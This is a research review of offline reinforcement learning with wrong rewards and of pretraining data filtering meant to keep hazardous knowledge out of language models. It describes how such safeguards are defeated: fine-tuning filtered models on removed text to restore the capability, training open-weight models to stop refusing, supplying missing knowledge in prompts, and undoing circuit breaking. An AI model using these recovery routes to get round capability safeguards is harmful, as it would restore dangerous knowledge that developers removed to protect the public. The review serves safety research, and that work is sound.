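The main evidence for this idea is an odd result in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023). Many agents performed well even when trained on logs with deliberately wrong rewards. The researchers set every reward to zero, replaced it with a random number between 0 and 1, or reversed its sign. The study compared five algorithms in about 16,000 training runs.

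### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In one task, Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot from the experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Another task used HalfCheetah, a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. The table shows average scores for ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

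| Log | Logging policy | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random actions | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Agents trained on the mediocre policy's log with wrong rewards scored about twice as high as the policy itself, and stayed upright for almost all of an episode's 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the policy. Reversed rewards penalise both staying upright and moving forward, so agents trained on them can't have learned this by maximising reward.

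Part of the improvement came from deleting the steps in which the robot fell. Li and colleagues did this before training on wrong rewards, but the true-reward column uses the full log. When they also deleted the falls before training on the true rewards, the score rose from 5.6 to 18.8 on the random-action log, but only from 84.8 to 88.1 on the mediocre policy's log.

They deleted the records of falls because a log normally marks a fall as the end of an episode, and a learner treats such an ending as a known state that lasts forever. A robot could then stay in states the log covers by falling. Without those records, the steps just before a fall lead to a state the log doesn't cover.

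### How pessimism keeps the agent going

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid in which an agent must reach a key and avoid lava within 20 steps. In 100 of the log's 500 episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there. In the other 400, it walks into the lava and the recording stops. A program that copies the most common action also walks into the lava and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, the method from Jin and colleagues, reaches the key and gets the highest possible score, 0.92, whether it is given the true rewards or any of the three kinds of wrong ones.

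With zero rewards, the routes differ only in their penalties for thin data. Suppose the penalty for each step is 1/√N, where N is the number of logged examples of that step. Each step to the key has 100 examples and a penalty of 0.1, so the penalties for 20 steps add up to 2. Each step to the lava has 400 examples and a penalty of 0.05. But if the agent reaches the lava after five steps, it has 15 steps left and no recorded action to take. The algorithm then assigns its lowest possible value, −16 in this example. The lava route scores −16.25 and the key route −2, so the agent goes to the key.

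The researchers call this a survival instinct, though nothing in the algorithm represents survival. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

maximise the value under the recorded rewards, subject to never leaving the support.

A pessimistic learner has to do well under every reward function consistent with the log, including those with a huge penalty everywhere outside the log's support. It therefore plans to stay within the support over the long run. Copying logged actions doesn't ensure this, because an action in the log can still lead to a state the log doesn't cover.

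### When staying within the log is enough

Staying within the log helps only if the policies that do so are good, a property Li and colleagues call positive data bias. They measure it using the policies that stay within the log's support and do best under one of the wrong rewards. If the true value of every such policy is within ε of the best policy's, the bias is 1/ε.

In the original hospital log, mild patients received A or B and severe patients received only A. A pessimistic learner trained on reversed outcomes would choose the worse drug for mild patients, A, and achieve a value of 0.68. If severe patients recover on B no more than 40% of the time, the best possible value is the mixed policy's 0.72, so ε is only 0.04. The loss is small because the log contains few options. If doctors had also tried a drug C on both groups and nobody given it had recovered, the same learner would give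 C to everyone.

An expert's log has positive bias because an agent can stay within it only by acting like the expert. A log can also have positive bias if bad episodes end early, as they do when Hopper falls. The researchers created a similar bias in 15 robot-arm tasks by treating success as a state that lasts forever and stopping failed attempts after 500 steps. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with reversed ones, while copying the logged actions succeeded 58% of the time.

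The theory also guarantees that if a log contains only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the log's support, a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data will visit only safe states with high probability. This holds even if the rewards are wrong, and even if the logging policy was unsafe, as long as engineers delete the unsafe states afterwards. But somebody has to recognise those states, and the proof doesn't address the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the support.

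Other work supports this mechanism. According to Li and colleagues, Shin, Dragan and Brown independently found that offline agents could learn well from zero or random rewards on robot logs from the same benchmark. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the effect deliberately to recover an expert's behaviour without exploring every alternative. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) limits a learner to actions that its data support. The resulting policies' scores on the learned and true rewards moved together during training, but with weaker restrictions they sometimes moved in opposite directions.

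### Where it failed

Wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score considerably when it trained on the Hopper log from many policies. That log contains many ways to stay upright, some much better than others, so the learner needs the reward to choose between them. PSPI, another provably pessimistic algorithm, kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps after training on this log with reversed rewards, but scored only 31. It had probably learned to stand almost still, since reversed rewards penalise forward movement.

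HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so episode length doesn't indicate how good the behavior was. On the mixed log in the table, agents trained on wrong rewards did worse than the policies that produced the log.

Two other popular algorithms, IQL and CQL, were also less reliable. IQL has no explicit pessimism, and CQL lowers its value estimates for actions outside the log. On a log from a mediocre policy for a walking robot, CQL scored 81 with true rewards and between 1 and 15 with wrong ones. But the wrong rewards may not have caused the low scores, because CQL scored only 2 with true rewards once the researchers deleted the falls from the log. They suspect that training became unstable without the marked endings. If so, deleting dangerous steps can itself make a learner fail.

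The successes also depended on tuning. Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each log and reward by testing agents on the true task, which an engineer who didn't know the true reward couldn't do.

A log's bias can also lead to behaviour its user doesn't want. Suppose a hospital log ends when a patient dies or goes home, without recording which happened. A pessimistic learner could treat recovery as a dead end and favour treatments that keep patients in hospital. The researchers warn that even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour when a log is badly biased, and that changing the rewards can't easily correct racial or gender bias in a log.

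### Deleting the dangerous steps

Li and colleagues tested the safety guarantee on 16 logs from a benchmark with two simulated robots. The tasks involve buttons, circles, goals and pushing objects, and the logs record a cost for each unsafe step. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with no other safety measure. They counted an agent as safe if its total cost stayed within a limit of about 34.

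ATAC met the limit on nine of the 16 tasks and PSPI on six. Taking the best specialised safety method for each task, the limit was met on seven; these methods used the full log and a target for the total cost. This is a good result for such a simple method, but the agents were far from visiting only safe states. ATAC's lowest cost on any task was about half the limit, although its training log contained no steps that incurred a cost.

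Both algorithms failed all four circle tasks, with costs 2.4 to 6 times the limit. The researchers suspect that a safe policy is hard to learn from these logs, because specialised methods struggled too, although one of them met the limit on one task. Each result averages only three runs, and the researchers chose the settings by measuring the agents' actual costs. They describe the results as preliminary.

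Deleting records also removes evidence of harm. Suppose 50 severe patients had received B and only five recovered. A learner with those records would choose A, which cures 40% of severe patients. If the hospital deleted the records to keep its program away from B, the additive model would again predict a 45% recovery rate with B, and a learner without pessimism would choose it.

But keeping the records is dangerous if the rewards are wrong. If the outcomes were labeled in reverse, a learner would choose B because so few patients recovered on it. Deletion makes sense when engineers trust the learner's pessimism more than its rewards. It is also sometimes the only ethical choice, because nobody should harm patients to teach a program what to avoid.

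### Joining steps from different episodes

Engineers might delete whole episodes that end badly instead of single steps. This can fail even if the learner never leaves the support.

Suppose one logged episode goes from state S to state M and another goes from M to G. Reaching G earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Value learning gives the step from M to G a value of 1, then gives the step from S to M a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The learned policy goes from S through M to G, though no logged episode did. This is called stitching, and pessimism doesn't prevent it if the log covers both steps well.

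Stitching, which means joining parts of different logged episodes into a new route, is usually useful. *GoldenStart* (2026) describes a standard test in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze by joining parts of undirected runs. But stitching is a problem if it lets an agent get from a state S to a dangerous state G. Deleting every episode that ran from S to G doesn't prevent this if the separate steps remain in other episodes. Engineers have to delete all records of one of the steps, which also removes the records of its harmless uses.

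Checking complete episodes is therefore a poor way to find out what a learner could do. If a task has ten stages with two options at each, a learner could combine 20 recorded steps into 1,024 routes. A log of 50 episodes could contain all 20 steps but at most 50 of the routes.

Stitching can also combine steps that are harmful only together. Suppose drug A on Monday followed by drug B on Tuesday damages the kidneys, and no patient in the log received both. If Tuesday's record doesn't include Monday's drug, the learner may join one patient's Monday to another's Tuesday and recommend the combination. If it does, the learner can tell that the log has no examples of B after A, and a pessimistic learner avoids the combination. The safety guarantee assumes that each recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

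### The case for wider coverage

Other researchers have improved offline learning by making logs more varied. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had agents explore without rewards, then added rewards for particular tasks to the resulting logs. On this data, ordinary learning algorithms matched or beat those designed for offline training. A varied log leaves fewer untried actions for a learner to overestimate.

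van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, found that random data can teach more than good examples. Their task was to assign factory jobs to machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible. They trained a pessimistic algorithm on schedules from simple dispatching rules, from a genetic algorithm (which improves schedules by repeated variation and selection), from both, or from random choices. The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones.

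| Source of training schedules | Source's own best result | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Both | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 28.2% | 10.7% |

The random log contained 7.7 times as many distinct situation-action pairs as the log from dispatching rules. Across the tested logs, better results were closely associated with this coverage but not with the average quality of the schedules. With 100 attempts at each problem, the policy trained on random schedules got within 5.9% of the best known results, slightly better than the genetic algorithm.

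But the advantage was modest. When van Remmerden and colleagues trained only on the smallest problems, results ranged from 11.6% to 11.9% across all four logs. Another algorithm, IQL, did slightly worse with random schedules than with any mixture that included schedules from the genetic algorithm.

Scheduling also suits random data unusually well. The reward at each step measures exactly how much that step delays completion, and all schedules for a problem have the same number of steps. When the researchers gave every episode a 10% chance of stopping at each step to vary the length, the result for random data worsened from 11.6% to 39.1%, compared with 27.4% for dispatching rules. Random data also lost its lead when they made the rewards less informative.

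These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A varied log gives a learner more to choose from, which helps if the rewards identify the good choices and can hurt if they don't. A narrow log limits both the damage from wrong rewards and how much the learner can improve.

### What it costs to fill a gap

Random treatment can injure patients, unlike random schedules in a simulator. A hospital could limit this risk by randomising only between treatments its doctors consider acceptable for a given patient, and it could record the probability it used.

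Suppose a hospital gives B to a random 5% of severe patients with healthy kidneys. Among 1,000 such patients, about 50 receive B, so the hospital can estimate their recovery rate with a standard error of at most about 0.07. If A cures 40% of these patients and B cures 20%, about ten fewer patients recover than if all 1,000 had received A. If B instead cures 90%, about 25 more recover, and giving B to the next 1,000 such patients would produce about 500 more recoveries than giving them A. A hospital that kept B out of its log could not learn B's cure rate from that log.

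If the log includes the probability, later analysts don't have to estimate it. They know that each of these patients on B should count 20 times, and that patients with poor kidney function had no chance of receiving B.

Whether to fill a gap in the log depends mainly on the worst plausible result of a trial. A shop that makes a bad recommendation loses a click, and the lender Monedo could calculate what its random loans cost. If one trial could kill a patient or wreck a machine, engineers have good reason to leave the gap and accept that they may miss a better policy.

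### When the agent starts acting again

A narrow log protects only while the agent learns from that log alone. An agent that can try new actions often uses optimism, the opposite of pessimism. Jiang and Xie describe optimism as encouraging exploration beyond the existing data, so an action that engineers deleted from the log for safety may be one of the first the agent tries.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) gives an example in which a log covers every option but one. An optimistic learner with a single decision to make picks the unexplored option, even if the log contains good alternatives.

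In the hospital, this means adding the 1/√N penalty to each drug's average instead of subtracting it. For severe patients, A scores 0.40 + 0.07 = 0.47. B has no data, so it gets the highest possible score, 1, and the next severe patient receives B. If B cures only 10% of severe patients, about eight will typically receive it before its score falls below A's. If it cures 30%, about 35 will, because a smaller difference takes more patients to detect.

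Pessimism generally works better when the learner has few decisions left to make, and optimism works better when it has many. Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm that shifts between the two and does nearly as well as the better one at any point. The algorithm limits the total reward lost while learning, but it doesn't forbid any particular action. In the hospital, it might delay the first trial of B without ruling it out.

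The original limit may also fail if the learner stays pessimistic. Whenever the agent goes outside what the log covers, by accident or through random variation in its actions, its new records extend that coverage. Wrong rewards that did little harm offline can then start to matter. With reversed rewards, every step that Hopper stays upright counts as a loss, so the best policy is to fall immediately. The offline agent had no records of falling, but an agent that learns from new trials would probably fall at some point, find that the losses stop, and learn to fall again.

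Li and colleagues suggest that offline learning could be a safe component of systems that later learn by acting. To keep the original limit, engineers would need a separate control that blocks forbidden actions before the agent takes them.

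## Does filtering training text remove a capability, and for how long?

A pessimism penalty keeps an offline agent from taking steps that engineers deleted from its log. A language model has no such penalty and will write about any subject, even one it has read little about. Developers who remove text about weapons from a pretraining set are therefore relying on the model to know too little to give useful answers, even to someone who gets past its refusals.

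This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that users can switch off any external safeguard and that the developer can't recall copies once they spread. Knowledge is also hard to remove after a model has learned it, which is the main argument for keeping it out from the start.

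### A classifier and a threshold

A filter uses a classifier to score how hazardous each document looks, and developers remove documents that score above a threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology text that might help someone make a weapon. It first checks each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern, so they stay in the training set. Developers can then drop all the others or have a small language model decide which to drop.

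Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% recall and 44% precision for this filter. In a training set of a million documents, 10,000 of them hazardous, a filter with those figures would remove 9,800 hazardous documents and about 12,500 harmless ones, and miss 200. Precision falls as hazardous documents become rarer. If only 1,000 documents were hazardous, the same filter would remove about 13 harmless documents for every hazardous one.

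The 200 missed documents matter because the same fact can appear in many documents. If misses are independent, a fact that appears in ten hazardous documents has an 18% chance of surviving the filter, and a fact that appears in 50 has a 64% chance. But misses often aren't independent. For example, a filter that looks for English terms could miss everything written in another language. A filter that misses some documents leaves a practical gap, where the subject is rare, instead of the structural gap developers want, where it never appears.

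Shilov and colleagues tested what happens when a filter misses some documents. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the ability to use Spanish, and deliberately left some of the Spanish stories in. Filtering became much less effective when even a few stories got through. Their own method keeps the flagged text but lets it change only a small set of neurons, which they switch off after training. Text on the same subject that the classifier missed also changed mostly those neurons. Missed documents weakened this method less than they weakened filtering, but in a test on Wikipedia it slowed learning of everything else by about 6%.

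Developers can lower a filter's threshold to miss fewer hazardous documents, but then they also remove more useful text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, suggest that this harms large models more than developers usually assume, though they studied filters for poor quality, not for hazards. On a sample of 670 million tokens from the web, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of five filtered versions. Large models even learned from documents with shuffled words. If they can learn from text that poor, they may also learn more from the hazardous text a filter misses, although the paper didn't test this.

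### From no effect to near chance

In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data and trained a model from scratch on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They compared it with a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons, the model trained on filtered text scored 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for the other model. Guessing would give 25%.

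The Anthropic team describe the drop from 33.7% to 30.8% as a reduction of a third, because the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. That is fair, but the unfiltered model had little of the capability to begin with. If a model can answer some questions and guesses the rest, a score of 33.7% means it can answer about 12% of them, and 30.8% means about 8%. At the threshold the team chose, the filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or ordinary science.

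Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested six kinds of classifier on hazardous and harmless documents written by language models. The best was a large model that followed written instructions about what counts as hazardous. But when they added it as a second step to a classifier that needed less compute and pretrained a model on the filtered text, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A filter's score on a test set is therefore weak evidence of how it will affect a model trained on the filtered text.

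O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, stopping once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP. They found that always picking the longest answer gets 46%, so they built two harder tests. One kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. The other had the model judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

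On the first of these tests, the filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models that had gone through circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. On the second, the filtered models scored at chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but their stricter filter removed over 8% of documents, so there could still be some loss that standard tests don't detect.

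The Anthropic result and this one probably differ for several reasons. O'Brien and colleagues covered a single subject, erred on the side of removing too much, and used tests that are harder to pass by guessing. Their unfiltered model also had more of the tested knowledge. The two results are compatible, since a filter can't remove knowledge that the model wouldn't have had anyway.

Filtering may not have worked on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company ran the model's pretraining data through hazard filters built earlier for GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut in this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found no sign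 that gpt-oss was worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, and suggest that results may depend on how developers filter.

But halving a dataset is very different from removing it. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, at least one copy remains 99.9% of the time. In terms of logged data, halving leaves fewer examples but almost the same support. The comparison also lacked a matched pair of models, and it concerned the halving, so it doesn't show what effect the hazard filters had. The result is good evidence that modest thinning doesn't work, but it provides almost no evidence about thorough removal. Casper and colleagues add that such cases are hard to compare because companies often don't publish how much they removed.

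### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or remove a whole page, even if only one sentence is unwanted, such as a sentence about a virus on a page about farming. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their goal was to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, and they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

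The experiments tested two versions of token filtering. In one, the model could read medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens, so the model never saw them. Across a wide range of thresholds, token filtering damaged medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, but did less damage to biology knowledge.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. Their largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. These ratios are large partly because prediction improves slowly as computing grows. If every tenfold increase in computing cut a model's average loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss about 17% higher. The 7,000-fold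 figure doesn't measure the work needed to restore the knowledge, because someone who wants it back can train on medical text alone.

Other tests confirmed the loss of ability. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. On open questions about health, models with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

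Even this method depends heavily on its classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by setting the threshold low enough to remove nearly all the medical text, but this also removed much of the other text. Larger models still learned most other subjects from what was left, but they did worse than models trained on less heavily filtered text.

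A model with no knowledge of a subject might be unable to learn to refuse questions about it. Earlier work found a similar problem with toxic language, where models that had read less of it were harder to train to respond to it properly. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then gave them new questions of both kinds. The model with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

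They think the placeholder model had an easy task because it only had to tell words it had trained on from words it hadn't. A toxic sentence, by contrast, consists mostly of familiar words. In line with this, the filtered models could recognise medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but probably not to refuse one branch of it and discuss another.

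### What it takes to restore the knowledge

Researchers usually measure how long a filter's effect lasts by training the filtered model further on the missing subject and recording how much text it needs to match an unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text on the subject, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of those safeguards and were the most resistant in all but one of the attacks. They also did not regain the knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the added safeguards. This matters because honest users often retrain a model for their own purposes and could remove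 a safeguard without meaning to.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP project, which supplied their 24,453 documents, spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Collecting the dangerous material itself would take rarer expertise. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a filtered model is protected much more by the scarcity of good text on the subject than by the cost of computing.

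Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data isn't scarce. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences, much as a text model predicts missing words, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers didn't need a classifier to identify the viral ones. This makes the study a cleaner test of durability than the ones on text, because few of the leaks can come from mislabelled data.

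Filtering worked as intended at first. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. For other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally. However, the filter's effect varied widely between virus families. One family accounted for about three-quarters of the damage to the largest model's predictions of missing amino acids, and for some other families the filter made hardly any difference to predictions about mutations.

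Training on the removed sequences then restored average performance at every model size. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The sequences are public, so restoring performance doesn't require assembling a $200,000 dataset first. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard for these models, and that controls on access to the models or the data may be necessary. Their results give some support to controlling data, since models mostly needed sequences from a virus family to predict that family well.

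In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression to try to make the removed capability harder to recover. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. At about 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. Its performance barely dropped on general text but got somewhat worse on biology.

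The filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The suppressed model took about 20 times as much text, 2.1 million tokens or some 20 novels, which is still a small amount. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model's advantage over one with token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest run. False alarms also do more harm with suppression, because a harmless document that ends up in the suppression set is not only lost from the training data but also used to train the model against useful knowledge.

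| Study | Model size | What the filter removed | Text on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | 305 million tokens, the most tested |
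| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | about 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens |

The last column shows how much text the filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one, except in the row for O'Brien and colleagues. The figures differ by a factor of about 10,000, mostly because the studies set different targets. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages but tested on medical papers. A filtered model that then trains on medical papers probably improves a lot just by learning their style, before it learns much medicine. Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from Wikipedia, and their unfiltered model had trained on those articles, so a filtered model had to learn far more to match it. A single number for how long filtering lasts would therefore be misleading without a description of the test that produced it.

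### Does the protection grow with the model?

The studies agree that a filter's initial effect grows with model size. Rathi and Radford found this for text, and Maiwald and colleagues found it for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also report that Roland and colleagues (2026) saw the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. The effect grows because an unfiltered model gets better at every subject as it gets larger, while a filtered one improves much less on the subject removed from its training data.

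Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical text to recover the capability, as a share of their pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share needed grew with model size, and they note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford's result.

Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies measure the text needed for recovery as a share of pretraining text, but set the amount of pretraining text differently. Rathi and Radford increased it in proportion to model size, which is common practice, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If recovery took a fixed amount of text at every model size, the share would fall as models grew in the first design and stay constant in the second. Glarou and Jaggi also gave larger models more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. With filtering alone, the text needed for recovery changed little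 between their smallest and largest models, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, but its share of pretraining text fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. Even with suppression, where the amount needed rose fivefold, the share fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%.

That can't be the whole explanation, because larger protein models also needed more text in absolute terms, at least up to a point. They learned faster from each example but had more to learn. The evidence is weaker for the largest model. Going from 650 million to 3 billion parameters raised the computing needed by a factor of three to six, but each token takes about four times as much computing to process in the larger model, so the number of tokens may not have risen at all. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, and they checked the largest one at only four points during recovery.

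For somebody deciding whether to release a model, the total cost of recovering the capability matters more than its share of pretraining. That total does seem to rise with model size, but from a very low level. If the cost for protein models kept rising in proportion to size, restoring the capability in a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost up to about $8,000, which would deter some people but not a well-funded group.

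The trends could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, which would make filtering less effective beyond some model size. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether models that learn more from each example will need stricter filters. Among the models in these studies with a publicly known size and a matched unfiltered version, the largest has 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. Larger experiments take a long time because each one requires pretraining a model from scratch, and a mistake in the filter may show only at the end. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on pretraining data as a powerful way to control what models can do, but expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

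### When the prompt contains the answer

A prompt can also supply missing knowledge, without further training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts from the models but not their ability to read and use a passage.

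Circuit breaking worked better here, because it disrupts how a model handles the subject wherever the information comes from. Using both methods gave the best protection overall, but none of the models resisted an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

How much this weakens filtering is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help, so the model adds little. The test supports that argument only for simple cases, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. A strong model might also connect many technical passages that a novice couldn't follow, which the test didn't measure. Models now commonly search the web, so this weakness in filtering matters more than it would for a model that works from memory alone.

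A company that keeps its model on its own servers can make use of the same weakness. It could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for users it has vetted. Rathi and Radford also argue that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it doesn't know, which would give the company's monitoring software more text in which to spot a dangerous request.

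### Medicine is not a weapon

None of these experiments measured whether a model could help someone cause mass harm. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, used medicine as a stand-in because models as small as theirs know too little about real hazards to show an effect. O'Brien and colleagues used exam-style questions about weapons-related biology, most of which test knowledge of facts. Making a weapon would also take planning, laboratory skill and the ability to work out why an attempt failed. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects the measures they used to biological risk.

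The stand-ins could make filtering look either less or more effective than it would be for hazardous knowledge. Medicine is a huge subject with millions of public papers, so it is probably easier to restore than knowledge that few people write about openly. But it is also familiar, and a classifier can learn to recognize it from plentiful examples. Hazardous knowledge often overlaps with ordinary research, and developers can't easily say where one ends and the other begins, so a filter for it may miss more documents or discard more useful ones than these results suggest.

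The results also do not carry over to every kind of unwanted behaviour. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering can work well, but that removing text that shows a simple tendency, such as toxic language, does not build a durable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A technical fact is precise and appears in a small part of the training set, so a model that never reads it is unlikely to produce it by accident, whereas a model can be rude using ordinary words and no special knowledge. They also tried adding documents full of false biology as well as filtering, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct. This gave little or no benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

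Computer security is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate what attackers need from what defenders need. They also ask whether a model could work out a dangerous capability from harmless documents. If so, even a classifier that never made a mistake would not be enough.

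## What does a filtered model do with the topics it was not trained on?

A filter checks documents one at a time, so it can miss a fact that no single document states but that follows from the training set as a whole. A model could still learn that fact because it learns from all the documents together.

### Naming a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) gave an early demonstration of this. The researchers labelled Paris "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements of its distance and direction from other cities, such as that Sydney was 16,900 km away. No statement linked the label to Paris or France, and every comparison city was at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't infer the answer from a nearby city. The researchers hid four more cities in the same way, with about 5,000 statements for each.

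A single distance puts the hidden city on a circle around the known one. A second distance generally narrows the location to two points, and a third shows which is right. The researchers added error to each distance, but thousands of distances together still determine the city.

They then asked the trained model to name the hidden city, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten trained models. For questions about local food, it put 57% probability on the right answer when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 without this training largely failed, even with up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, which suggests that the trained models had worked out the locations during training rather than while answering.

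In another task, each document recorded one toss of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' answers were not very accurate, but the probabilities they gave identified which coin they had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

The ability was unreliable. Models often failed to describe more complicated mathematical functions. The training sets also contained little besides the relevant clues, whereas in web text the clues are scattered among millions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so the conclusion is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

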